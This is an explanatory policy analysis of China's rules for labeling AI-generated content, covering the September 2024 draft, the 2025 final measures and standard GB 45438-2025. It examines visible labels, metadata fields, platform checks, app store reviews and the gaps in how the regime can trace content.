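# China's September 2024 Draft Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content

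## Where the draft came from and how it became binding

On 14 September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published the Draft Measures, which set out who must label AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. A draft mandatory national standard published the same day explained how to label them. The final versions of both have been in force since 1 September 2025. They cover generation services such as chatbots and image generators, platforms where people post the results, app stores, and users.

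An explicit label is one that a user can plainly see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" on an image. An implicit label is one that a company writes into a file's data, where users do not readily notice it.

The draft was a response to deception, including fraud, impersonation and false news. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, described the proposals as the authorities' latest effort against AI-related fraud. It cited figures from the Chinese startup RealAI showing that criminals used AI to steal more than 185 million yuan (about $26 million) in the first five months of 2024, up from 16.7 million yuan in all of 2023. These are one company's estimates, and better counting may explain some of the elevenfold increase. In the same month as the draft, state television reported that blackmailers were using face-swapping tools and victims' selfies to forge indecent photos,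 according to a legal commentary on Conventus Law.

The regulator was at least as concerned about false news. The notice that issued the Final Measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), comes with official answers to reporters' questions, which cite misuse of the technology and the growing spread of false information. *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, collects cases from the months between the draft and the final rules. Videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the head of the phone maker Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views around the October 2024 holiday. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child under rubble circulated. On 14 March 2025, the day the final rules appeared, the Ministry of Public Security announced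 its findings on a user who had invented a celebrity's gambling losses with an app's AI writing feature. The user was detained for eight days. The police could do this without a labeling rule, whose purpose is to warn readers before such a story spreads.

### The duties that already existed

Chinese companies already had to label much of this material. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) traces the duty to 2019 rules on online audio and video. Those rules required a "prominent" label on inauthentic recordings made with deep learning or virtual reality, but did not define "prominent" in technical terms. The algorithm recommendation rules, in force since March 2022, extended the duty to platforms. Under Article 9 of those rules, a service that recommends content by algorithm and discovers unlabeled synthetic information must label it before transmitting it further.

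Most of the present system comes from the Deep Synthesis Provisions, China's rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media, in force since 10 January 2023. Article 16 requires services to add a technical mark that doesn't interfere with use, and to keep logs. Article 17 requires a visible label, but only for services that may confuse or mislead the public. These include chatbots and writing tools that simulate a person, voice synthesis and imitation, face editing, and immersive virtual scenes, according to the English text on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. Other services only had to offer a labeling function and tell users about it, as Conventus Law explains. The Final Measures still refer to both articles, so the test of public confusion still determines when a generation service must add an explicit label.

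The 2023 interim measures on generative AI added little on labeling. According to Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023), they took effect on 15 August 2023 and told providers to tag images, videos and other output as the Deep Synthesis Provisions required. Ten days later TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a more detailed practice guide. Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023) records that the committee had released a draft on 8 August and asked for comments by 11 August. The draft even set a minimum text height on screen, but companies did not have to follow the guide.

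So the binding rules required companies to label content without specifying how large a label had to be or what the hidden mark should contain, and the guide that covered those details was voluntary. The 2022 rule also required platforms to label synthetic content once they discovered it, but gave them no common mark to look for. Some platforms had acted on their own. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, already required creators to label AI content before the draft, according to TechNode's *China drafts national law on labeling AI-generated content* (2024).

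The September 2024 package filled this gap by specifying the labels and requiring platforms to check for them. It also widened the list of services that require explicit labels. *China's Action in Regulating AI-Generated Content*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, points out that the draft standard covered text-to-image and text-to-video tools, which the Deep Synthesis Provisions had not listed by name.

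### How the documents fit together

Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, calls the structure "1+1+N", meaning one normative document (the Measures), one mandatory national standard and a growing number of practice guides. His February 2026 article is translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. In its answers to reporters, the CAC says the Measures assign responsibilities but do not cover practical operation, for which the standard gives the methods.

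An image generator, for example, is subject to several layers of rules. Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions determines whether the service could confuse the public. If it could, Article 4 of the Final Measures requires a prominent label at a suitable place on each picture, and the standard sets the label's wording, position and minimum size. For the implicit label, Article 5 of the Final Measures requires the provider's name or code in the file metadata. The standard sets the format, and a practice guide from TC260 gives the rules for the code.

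Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that standards with the prefix GB are compulsory, while those in the GB/T series are only recommended. It argues that GB standards can matter more to a compliance officer than the legal provisions. The Measures are a "normative document" that refines duties in older rules and leaves punishment to existing law, but Article 11 requires service providers to follow mandatory national standards. The draft already included this duty, as CGTN's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024) reported on the day of its release.

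Chinese regulators issued the rule and its standard together, which Trivium China's *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025) says "rarely happens" and interprets as a sign of closer coordination between policymakers and engineers. This let companies start building labeling systems in March 2025 without guessing at the format.

### The consultation

The CAC took comments on the Draft Measures until 14 October 2024 and on the draft standard until 13 November. *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling*, a note by the law firm CMS, mistakenly gives 15 October for the Measures. The Xinhua report in China Daily's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024), CGTN, Conventus Law and SESEC all give 14 October.

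The standard was issued before the Measures. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), numbered GB 45438-2025, was issued on 28 February 2025. The Measures are dated 7 March, and the Cyberspace Administration of China first published them on 14 March in *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

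Little is on record about who commented on the draft. The CAC describes broad consultation and several rounds of technical trials, but its answers to reporters don't name any commenters or attribute specific changes to them. The CAC does present Article 9, which lets users request files without an explicit label, as a response to public concerns and the needs of industry. But CMS and Conventus Law both describe that option as part of the draft, so any industry request that led to it came before September 2024. Yu writes that leading platforms took part extensively in pilot tests, which may have given them more influence than the public comment period did.

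The clearest comments on record come from the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, which gathered feedback from European companies. SESEC reports two questions about the draft standard. The first is how a company should label content that is partly AI-generated and partly original. The second is how generation services and dissemination platforms should decide whether to mark content in its metadata as confirmed, possible or suspected AI-generated content.

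Platforms got an answer to the second question in the Measures, not in the standard. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* explains that platforms treat content as confirmed when they find an implicit label, as possible when only the user has declared it, and as suspected when they find neither but detect other evidence. The Chamber's question probably didn't produce this answer, since the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright found the same distinction in the Draft Measures, and Conventus Law describes the same tests there. In Geopolitechs' translation, GB 45438-2025 assigns the codes 1, 2 and 3 to the three classes but gives no criteria for choosing among them. A generation service would presumably always write 1, since it knows what it has made, but the standard doesn't say so.

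The question about mixed work went unanswered. GB 45438-2025 defines AI-generated content as content that AI technology generates or synthesizes, but it sets no threshold for how much of a work that must be. The closest guidance is an annex listing typical services that need explicit labels, including those that "significantly alter" information. This suggests that a heavily edited photograph needs a label but a spelling correction does not. However, the annex is not binding, and it doesn't address an essay half written by a person and half by a chatbot. Other problems also remained. *Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations*, a Chinese law journal article, criticizes the Final Measures for overlapping duties among the parties, uneven standards of performance and a lack of remedies.

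### How far the final text departs from the draft

Trivium China, a policy research firm, judged that "very little has changed from the original draft." That looks right for the main duties, though the framing of the rules changed more. The legal summaries of the draft already describe the two kinds of label, the three-way sorting by platforms, users' duty to declare AI content, and the six-month logs for files without an explicit label.

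| | Draft Measures, September 2024 | Final Measures, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bodies | CAC | CAC, the ministries for public security and for industry and information technology, and the national broadcasting regulator |
| Stated purpose | Includes national security | Omits national security and opens with the healthy development of AI |
| Scope | Exempts bodies that do not serve the public in China | Has no exemption clause and refers to three earlier rules |
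| Start date | In 2024, day left open | 1 September 2025 |

The three extra signatures matter mainly for enforcement. Norton Rose Fulbright read the draft as leaving enforcement to the CAC, whereas Article 13 of the Final Measures also names the telecommunications, public security and broadcasting authorities. Joint issue was also the usual practice. The industry and public security ministries had both signed the Deep Synthesis Provisions in 2022.

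China Daily, CGTN and SESEC all give national security as an aim of the draft, but the phrase does not appear in the Chinese text of the final Article 1. The omission stands out because the phrase is in Article 1 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and in the generative AI measures of 2023. It is weak evidence of a change of aim, though, because Yu was still defending the labeling system in 2026 as a way of "safeguarding national security." The new opening words about healthy development suggest that the four agencies wanted the rules to look friendlier to industry, but the underlying law did not change.

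According to lawyers' summaries from Conventus Law, CMS and Norton Rose Fulbright, the draft excluded organizations that develop or use the technology without offering services to the public in China. This evidence is secondhand and not the draft's Chinese wording. Article 2 of the final measures has no such exclusion and covers any provider that falls under the algorithm recommendation rules, the Deep Synthesis Provisions or the generative AI measures.

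That reference restores much of the exemption. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the generative AI measures, exempts companies, research institutes and other bodies that do not offer generative AI to the public in China. A hospital that runs a chatbot for its own doctors is therefore exempt under that article. It is less clear whether a firm that sells face-swapping tools only to advertising agencies is exempt, because Article 2 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions covers anyone who uses the technology to provide internet information services in China and makes no exception for services closed to the public. Such a firm could still point to GB 45438-2025, which defines a generation service as one that serves the public. The CAC's answers also keep an older exception, under which separate state rules on labels prevail where they exist for activities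 such as news publishing, film production or artistic creation.

The change in start date affected every company. CMS reports that the draft was to take effect in 2024, with the day left blank. Comments on the standard closed on 13 November, so a 2024 start would have left less than seven weeks to finish both texts and for companies to comply. The final rules gave companies five and a half months from publication. The CAC attributed the delay to the complexity of the labeling technology and the experience of the trials, and said companies needed time to understand the rules and build the functions.

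## Labels that people can see or hear

A generation service's duty to add an explicit label depends on the public-confusion test in Article 17(1) of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Article 4 of the Final Measures adopts this test without defining it further.

### Which services must label

In Article 17(1), the Cyberspace Administration of China listed chatbots and writing tools, voice synthesis, face editing and immersive scenes, then added any other service that generates information content or significantly alters it. That catch-all could cover almost any image or video generator, but companies had to infer this. Annex B of GB 45438-2025, which the agency proposed, explicitly adds text-to-image services, music creation, and video made from text or a still picture. It keeps both the catch-all and the condition about public confusion.

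Some lawyers read the draft more narrowly. Conventus Law described the audio rule as covering human voices and the image rule as covering faces, and thought other sounds and pictures probably needed only an optional label. Article 4 of the Final Measures refers to audio and images without those limits. The draft's wording may not have been narrower than the final text, though, since the draft standard, as SESEC noted, already listed text-to-image and text-to-video tools.

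The confusion test is vague because neither the Measures nor the standard specifies whether it depends on how realistic the output looks, who sees it, or what the user does with it. The maker of a cartoon generator could argue that nobody mistakes a cartoon for a photograph. The test is even harder to apply to music. A cloned voice can mislead listeners into believing a particular person spoke, but an AI-composed tune could only mislead them about whether a human wrote it, and the rules do not specify whether that counts as confusion.

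In 2024, Ma Ce, an internet lawyer at Zhejiang Kinding Law Firm, said in Sixth Tone's *China Proposes Mandatory Labeling of AI-Generated Content* that the draft had no clear definition of the content that needs a label. The final text did not add one. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, the law journal article that criticized the Measures for uneven standards, also says labeling is difficult in professional fields and new applications, and suggests exceptions as the technology develops.

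A cautious company will probably label all its generated content, because the CAC, in answers to reporters that Geopolitechs reproduces, told providers to label generated text, audio, images, video and virtual scenes without repeating the condition that the content might confuse the public.

The labels have another weakness when only part of a work is AI-made, a case European companies asked about during the consultation. If a filmmaker puts ten seconds of generated footage into an hour-long documentary, a label in the opening frame doesn't tell viewers which ten seconds were generated.

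### Wording, position and size

A label in words must name both the technology, as "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI", and the method, as "生成" (generated), "合成" (synthesized) or both. The shortest label that qualifies is "AI生成" (AI-generated). A notice reading "AI-assisted" would not name either method. The standard gives the words for the method only in Chinese, so a service with an English interface has no approved wording.

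GB 45438-2025 sets these formats:

| Medium | Form | Position | Minimum size or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or an "AI" corner mark | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | None, but font and color must be legible |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Lettering 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken notice or Morse rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | None, but speech must be at normal speed and the rhythm clear |
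| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame; the end and middle are optional extras | Lettering 5% of the shortest side, for 2 seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening scene; later labels are optional | Lettering 5% of the shortest side, no set duration |
| Chat or other interface | Words | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | Continuous display, no set size |

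#### Text

The corner mark is a small badge beside the text that needs only the letters "AI". The English translation by Geopolitechs calls it a "superscript". In an article also translated by Geopolitechs, Yu Yonghe, the CAC bureau head who described the "1+1+N" structure, justifies the mark by arguing that text and audio are less information-dense than pictures, so a label interferes more with reading or listening. The regulator modeled the mark on the "TM" sign on trademarks and the "CCC" sign on certified products, and wanted it not to interfere with later editing.

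Corner marks were already in the draft standard, but the version that contains only "AI" may be new. Conventus Law reported that the draft allowed "text or badges" and that the label should contain both word elements. If that summary is exact, the regulator dropped the second element for corner marks before issuing the final standard. But the lawyers may have combined two separate rules in one sentence, so this is weak evidence of a change.

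A single label is enough for a text of any length, and it can come at the end. The publisher of an AI-written novel could therefore put one small "AI" after the last line, where readers who don't finish the book wouldn't see it.

#### Audio

A spoken notice needs the same two elements as a written one. The standard defines normal Chinese speech as about 120 to 160 characters a minute, so "AI生成", with four syllables, takes roughly 1.5 to 2 seconds. The full eight-character form "人工智能生成合成" takes 3 to 4 seconds.

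The alternative is a rhythm (short-long, short-short) that spells "AI" in Morse code. According to Yu, it is allowed because some recordings are very short or unsuited to a long announcement. The CAC also describes the rhythm as cheap for companies to adopt. The option was already in the Draft Measures, where Conventus Law found "voice or rhythm markers."

The rhythm is probably the weakest of the explicit labels. A listener will hear four beeps, but someone who does not know Morse code, or has never heard of the rule, will not learn from them that the voice is synthetic. As with text, the only label in an hour-long recording can come at the end.

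For voice assistants, customer service lines and navigation, the standard counts the start and end of each round of interaction as the start and end of the audio. That suggests a smart speaker should give a notice with every exchange. Under Article 4, products with a screen can instead show a prominent notice in the interface.

#### Images and video

The size rule for pictures and video is a simple proportion. For a frame *w* pixels wide and *h* pixels high, playing at *f* frames a second:

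- lettering height ≥ 0.05 × the smaller of *w* and *h*
- number of labeled frames ≥ 2 × *f*

In a vertical phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels, the label's lettering must be at least 54 pixels high, which is 5% of the shortest side (0.05 × 1080). At 30 frames a second, the label must appear in the opening frame and stay up for at least 60 frames (2 × 30). If the video fills a phone screen 7 centimeters wide, 54-pixel letters are about 3.5 millimeters tall. A horizontal video of 1920 by 1080 also needs 54-pixel letters, but they are only about 2 millimeters tall on the same phone held upright, because the picture shrinks to fit the screen's width.

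A label shown for the two-second minimum takes up 13% of a 15-second clip but 0.3% of a ten-minute video. Anyone who joins late or skips the opening misses it. The minimum is measured at normal playback speed, so a viewer watching at double speed sees a two-second label for one second.

The draft of the voluntary 2023 guide called for a continuously displayed label wherever a service presented AI-generated content, according to Akin Gump, with text at least 20 pixels high or covering at least 0.3% of the screen. For a video like the one above, the 2025 standard requires much larger letters but lets them disappear after two seconds.

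It is less clear whether the September 2024 draft required a permanent label on videos. Sixth Tone reported that the label had to appear at the beginning and stay visible at all times in a corner of the screen. Conventus Law described one label at the beginning and another at a suitable place "within the video display area", and did not mention continuous display. Both also say that services could show further labels during the video, which would be pointless if one were always on screen.

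The final Article 4 may explain the discrepancy. Its Chinese text requires prominent labels in the opening frame *and* at a suitable place around the video player, though Geopolitechs translates the "and" as "or". A notice beside the player could stay up for the whole video without being part of the picture. Sixth Tone may have been describing a similar clause in the draft. If so, the final rules did not drop a requirement for permanent labels, because the draft never had one.

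The English summaries do not show whether the numbers changed. SESEC says the draft standard covered the size and placement of labels, but neither SESEC nor Conventus Law gives the 5% or two-second figures.

Cropping easily removes these labels because they sit at an edge or corner. Turning the 1080 by 1920 video into a square typically cuts 420 rows of pixels from the top and 420 from the bottom, along with any label in a corner. If a video has only the minimum label, cutting the first two seconds removes it too. Article 10 of the Final Measures bans "malicious" removal, but people also crop and trim videos for ordinary reasons. A label across the middle of the picture would survive more cropping, but it would also spoil the picture, which is presumably why the standard keeps labels to the side.

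#### Virtual scenes and chat interfaces

The label in a virtual scene follows the same size rule as a video label, but the standard sets no minimum duration for the opening label. Later labels are optional, so a user could spend an hour in the scene after seeing one brief label. Conventus Law's account of the draft also describes a compulsory label on the start screen and optional ones afterward.

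A chatbot can satisfy the rule with a line of text that stays at the bottom of the screen, without marking each reply. The standard also allows the notice near the answer, at the top of the screen or in the background. The Draft Measures already let text services put the label in the interface, but Article 4 requires image generators to put it in the picture itself.

### Downloads and unlabeled copies

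The last paragraph of Article 4 requires providers that offer functions for "downloading, reproducing, or exporting" content to make sure that the file itself contains an explicit label that meets the requirements (English text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025, from a database of AI laws and policies). A chatbot that lets users export a conversation would have to put "AI生成" or the corner mark in the exported document, even if its screen already shows a permanent notice.

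The Draft Measures also contained this rule, which CMS described as a duty to make labels persist in downloaded or exported content. It works best for images and video, which people usually share as files. It fits copied text less well, because Article 4 mentions copying but places the duty on "files", and a paragraph on a clipboard isn't really a file. The rule also doesn't cover screenshots that users take with their own phones, since the provider isn't offering that function.

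Users can also ask for a file with no explicit label. An advertising studio, for example, may want a clean image to combine with other artwork. Under Article 9 the provider may agree if:

- its user agreement sets out the user's duty to label the content and responsibility for its use
- it keeps logs, including information on who received the file, for at least six months

The provider can also refuse, since the article's wording is "may". The draft had the same two conditions. SESEC presented the exception as a way to avoid "one-size-fits-all" restrictions.

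The exception moves the labeling duty to the user. According to the CAC's answers to reporters, anyone who receives an unlabeled file must declare that it is synthetic and add an explicit label before releasing it to the public. Article 10 imposes this duty only on users who publish through an online platform. Someone who prints an unlabeled image on a shop poster therefore seems to be covered by the CAC's answer but not by Article 10.

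Article 9 waives only the explicit label. The provider must still write the implicit label into the file metadata, so a platform can check for that label if the user uploads the file without declaring that it is AI-generated.

The logs are the other safeguard. Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to verify users' identities, such as through a phone or identity card number, so a provider should be able to trace a log entry to a real person. But the Final Measures do not require the provider to ask why a user wants a copy without a visible label, or to check later whether the user labeled it. If the picture causes harm more than six months after the request, the provider may already have deleted the record of who requested it.

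## Labels inside the file and the checks platforms must make

Article 5 of the Final Measures has no public-confusion test, so the duty to add implicit labels covers all AI-generated content, as Bond and Ren (2025) point out in *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*. A service that generates cartoons nobody would mistake for real may not need a visible label, but it must still add an implicit one.

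### What the label contains

The Standardization Administration of China sets the format of the label inside the file in Annex E of GB 45438-2025. The label is a single string of text with seven fields, stored in the file metadata under a name that includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content).

| Field | Content | Who it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it possibly is, 3 if someone suspects it is | The content itself |
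| ContentProducer | Name or code | Generation service |
| ProduceID | Unique number for this piece of content | Generation service |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional data to protect the content and label from changes | Generation service |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code | Dissemination platform |
| PropagateID | Unique number for this piece of content | Dissemination platform |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional data to protect the content and label from changes | Dissemination platform |

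When the generation service first writes the label, no platform has handled the file, so the service also puts its own name and number in the platform's fields. A file may hold only one such label, so a platform has to update the existing one.

No field identifies the person who typed the prompt. ProduceID is a number that the generation service could look up in its records, so tracing a picture to its maker requires the service's help. The producer's code can be a company's registration number or a citizen's identification number, according to Bond and Ren. The standard defines providers to include individuals who offer a generator to the public, so a hobbyist who runs one might have to put a personal ID number in every picture. The standard also calls for values made up mainly of unaccented letters, digits and common symbols, which favors codes over company names in Chinese.

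The reserved fields are the label's only built-in protection against tampering, and companies can leave them unused. The standard's one example is a hash, a short string that software computes from data and that changes if the data changes. The standard calls this a digital signature, but the example's 40 characters are the length of a plain hash from the older SHA-1 method. A real signature also depends on a secret key. Without a key, someone who altered a label could compute a new hash to match. Each company chooses its own method, so a platform may be unable to check a generator's protection even where it exists.

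Annex E does not specify where each type of file should store the label. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, covered this for images in a practice guide on JPEG, PNG, GIF, WebP, TIFF and HEIF files. It adopted the guide on 28 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025). Companies had known the fields since March, but they got the final image guide only four days before the rules took effect.

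The core of the format dates from the draft standard, which required the same elements according to Conventus Law, although its summary doesn't give the field names. Zhang reported in *China to require labels for AI-generated content as tech brings fresh challenges* that the draft only encouraged metadata tags. According to Conventus Law's more detailed account, the draft made the metadata label compulsory and encouraged only the watermark, as the final rules do.

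### How a platform checks an upload

Article 6 of the Final Measures, which Geopolitechs reproduces in Chinese and English, gives platforms three checks in a fixed order:

| Check | What the platform finds | Notice beside the post | Label value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the metadata | An implicit label that clearly marks the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| 2. Look for a user declaration | No implicit label, but the user has declared the content | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
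| 3. Consider other evidence | No implicit label or declaration, but an explicit label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

In each case the platform must also write its own name or code and content number into the metadata. The values 1, 2 and 3 don't appear in Article 6 but come from matching the article's three notices to the grades in Annex E. Inside Privacy (2025) also interprets the rules as requiring platforms to record the grade. If all three checks find nothing, the platform publishes the post without a notice, though the post may still be AI-generated.

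A platform that finds metadata marking a file as AI-generated must tell the public that the content is definitely AI-generated, even though metadata can be false. It can seem odd, then, that without that metadata, a user's own admission of using AI leads only to a notice that the content "may" be generated. This is presumably because the platform can't confirm the admission. A picture with "AI生成" (AI-generated) printed in the corner, but no metadata or declaration, gets the weakest notice, perhaps because anyone can add those words to a picture.

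The metadata check also makes the public-confusion test much less important. A platform that finds an implicit label on a cartoon must put a prominent notice beside it, even if the generation service did not have to add a visible label. Bond and Ren note that platforms may have to label more content than generation services do, and ask whether this burden is excessive. But platforms would probably find it easier to label every such file than to judge which ones might confuse people.

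The check works less well for text. A paragraph copied from a chatbot into a post has no file metadata, so the platform must start with the user's declaration. The same can happen with pictures from foreign tools that do not write the Chinese label. Some US companies, including OpenAI and Google, have voluntarily adopted C2PA, a different system for recording where content came from, according to OCPL. Neither the Measures nor GB 45438-2025 mentions C2PA. A Chinese platform could reasonably treat a C2PA record as a trace of generation, but it would then label the picture "suspected" even if the record clearly identified the generator.

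The final rules are stricter than the draft about suspected content. In Conventus Law's summary of the draft, content with signs of generation "can be identified" as suspected, which gave platforms some choice over the classification, though the notice was compulsory once they made it. The Chinese text of the final Article 6 has no "can" and requires a platform that detects such signs to classify the content as suspected and add the notice. The English translation in AGORA still has "can be identified", so people who rely on it could miss the change. The practical difference is probably small, because platforms have no duty to look for such signs.

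### One picture on two platforms

Suppose someone makes a picture with an image generator and posts it on Weibo. Another user downloads it and posts it on Douyin. All three companies follow the standard, and the metadata survives each step. The codes below are invented and shorter than real ones.

| Field | Leaving the generator | After posting on Weibo | After reposting on Douyin |
|---|---|---|---|
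| Label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ContentProducer | GEN | GEN | GEN |
| ProduceID | G-001 | G-001 | G-001 |
| ReservedCode1 | Generator's hash, if any | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| ContentPropagator | GEN | WEIBO | DOUYIN |
| PropagateID | G-001 | W-778 | D-305 |
| ReservedCode2 | Empty | Weibo's hash, if any | Douyin's hash, if any |

Both platforms tell their users that the picture is AI-generated. The copy on Douyin still identifies the generator, but it no longer shows that the picture was once on Weibo. If the picture illustrated a false story that began on Weibo, an investigator with only the Douyin copy could ask the generator's provider who made the picture and ask Douyin who uploaded it. The file would not lead the investigator to the Weibo post, even if Weibo still had a record of it.

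In the standard's example, the generator's hash covers the file's metadata. If that includes the platform fields, the hash stops matching as soon as Weibo lawfully fills them in, and a later check could flag a normal repost as tampering. The generator can avoid this by hashing only fields that stay the same, but the standard doesn't specify this.

Suppose the picture loses its metadata before it reaches Weibo. If the user declares that the picture is AI-generated, Weibo states that it may be and writes a new label with the value 2. If the user declares nothing but Weibo detects traces of generation, the value is 3. If Weibo detects nothing either, the picture appears without a label. In all three cases, the file can no longer be traced to its generator, and Annex E has no rule on what Weibo should write in ContentProducer when it doesn't know the source.

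Read literally, none of the three checks in Article 6 covers the repost on Douyin. Douyin finds an implicit label, but its value of 2 means only that the picture is possibly AI-generated. The metadata check applies when the label *clearly* marks the content as generated, and the other two apply only when the platform finds no implicit label. It would be sensible for Douyin to keep the 2 and repeat Weibo's notice, and platforms probably do something like that, but neither the Measures nor the standard requires it.

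### Why the rules rely on metadata

Platforms can easily lose a file's label because ordinary handling can strip the metadata, even when no one means to evade the rules, as OCPL reported in mid-2026. A digital watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. Article 5 encourages generation services to add watermarks but doesn't require them to, and GB 45438-2025 permits watermarks but sets no technical requirements for them.

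When the CAC published the Final Measures in March 2025, it said that watermarks in multimedia files and hidden marks in text were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. Yu Yonghe, the CAC bureau head, explained this more fully in the February 2026 article that Geopolitechs translated. He accepts that the industry regards watermarking as robust, but argues that it demands more technical skill than many small and medium-sized sites have. The CAC therefore chose visible labels and metadata, which he describes as moderately difficult to implement, and let companies decide how to protect the label.

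This argument is more convincing for platforms than for generation services. A small forum would struggle to read watermarks, especially if every generator used a different kind. But the generators would have to add them, and the major ones Yu names (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qianwen and Wenxin) belong to companies with plenty of engineers. The CAC could have required watermarks from the largest generators while letting small platforms read only the metadata, an option Yu doesn't discuss.

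Watermarks would have given investigators another way to trace a file that had lost its metadata, though OCPL says processing and deliberate attacks can damage them. Yu lists watermarking, detection and the mutual recognition of implicit labels across platforms as areas for further work, so the present format may be only a first version.

#### Recording only the latest platform

Yu also defends the loss of history in the Weibo and Douyin example. He agrees that recording every platform would make content easier to trace, but says it would raise the cost of sending, storing and processing files.

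The storage part of that argument looks weak. A platform code, a content number and a short hash might take 150 characters, so ten reposts would add about 1.5 kilobytes to a picture of perhaps 1,000 kilobytes, or 0.15%. The processing burden is harder to judge, because platforms would have to agree on how to read and check a growing chain of entries, some of them from companies that no longer exist. A full chain would also show every platform where a file had been, which some users would not want strangers to see.

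This choice limits what the system can trace. The label identifies the generator and the latest platform but doesn't record the route between them, although Yu describes the system as providing "end-to-end traceability".

#### Leaving detection optional

Article 6 requires platforms to read the metadata in every case, but to mark suspected content only once they have detected something. This fits Yu's account. He says the rules do not make detection compulsory, because platforms differ in their ability to recognize generated content, and that they combine users' declarations with whatever traces platforms identify. Legal summaries often describe the duty more broadly. OCPL, for instance, writes that platforms "must actively detect" AI-generated content.

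Research on detectors supports the decision. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI, but only 55% when AI had changed part of a real photograph. Detectors trained on one model's images can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models, and do worse still on compressed or altered copies. A detector that worked well when a platform installed it could therefore be unreliable a year later.

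On a large platform, even a good detector makes many mistakes. Xiaohongshu, a social media app also called Rednote, receives more than 9 million posts a day by OCPL's count. If humans made nearly all of them and a detector wrongly flagged only 1%, the platform would put false notices on about 90,000 posts a day. A strict legal duty to find AI content would give platforms a reason to accept such errors, since missing it could bring a penalty.

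Making detection optional gives platforms a reason to avoid it. A platform that invests in detection will find more traces of AI generation, so it will have more posts to mark and more complaints to handle. Some large platforms do it anyway. Douyin uses technical tools to find and label suspected AI material that creators have not declared, according to Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025).

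TC260 has drafted a practice guide on designing and testing detectors for text, images, audio and video. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines for Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) gives 6 July 2025 as the date the consultation on the draft closed. OCPL calls the guidance on detection non-binding and vague. It also notes that GB 45438-2025 sets measurements for visible labels but no accuracy level for detection, so regulators have no fixed standard for deciding whether a platform's detector is good enough.

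### What app stores must check

Article 7 is meant to detect, before release, services that do not label AI-generated content. When an app store reviews an app for listing or launch, it must ask the developer whether the app offers AI generation. If it does, the store must check "materials" on how the app labels its content. Bond and Ren note that the Measures do not define these materials, but presume that developers should at least show how they apply explicit and implicit labels.

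The draft seems to have required a different check. Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations* describes a duty to verify that the labeling function was switched on before an app became available, and Conventus Law describes a check that the developer offered the required functions. A store might therefore have had to generate a test picture and inspect the result. The final text lets it read the developer's documents instead. Reading documents is less work for stores, which review large numbers of apps, but a developer could submit a good description of a labeling system that doesn't work.

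The final rule adds a question about whether the app generates content, which neither summary mentions in the draft. The question helps identify apps with another main purpose, such as a photo editor with one AI feature. The check depends on an honest answer, and Article 7 doesn't require the store to test the app again after launch. Browser-based generators don't go through an app store.

Neither the draft nor the final version sets a specific consequence for an app store that approves an unlabeled service. Conventus Law thought the draft implied that stores must help regulators by removing apps that broke the rules, but the final Article 7 covers only the review before listing or launch.

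### What users must do, and the ban on tampering

Users who publish AI-generated content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labeling function. Article 6 requires the platform to provide that function and remind users to use it. The declaration matters most when the metadata is missing, because the platform may have no other evidence that the content is AI-generated.

The Measures do not set a specific penalty for users who fail to declare AI-generated content, so platforms largely rely on their own terms of service. Xiaohongshu warns that it will show undeclared AI posts to fewer people and may suspend or ban accounts for repeated or severe violations, according to OCPL.

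Article 10 also bans anyone, including people unconnected to the original post, from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the required labels. Nobody may provide tools or services for this purpose, or harm other people's rights through improper labeling. Zhang reports that the draft also banned tampering and improper labeling. Zhang does not mention the clause on tools, but a short news article could easily have left it out.

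The ban covers only acts done "maliciously", a word the Measures do not define. Selling a label-removal service probably breaks the rule, while losing the metadata when resizing a picture probably doesn't. It is less clear whether the ban covers a designer who removes a corner label because a client dislikes it and then posts the picture without declaring it as AI-generated. The designer has broken the duty to declare but may not have acted maliciously.

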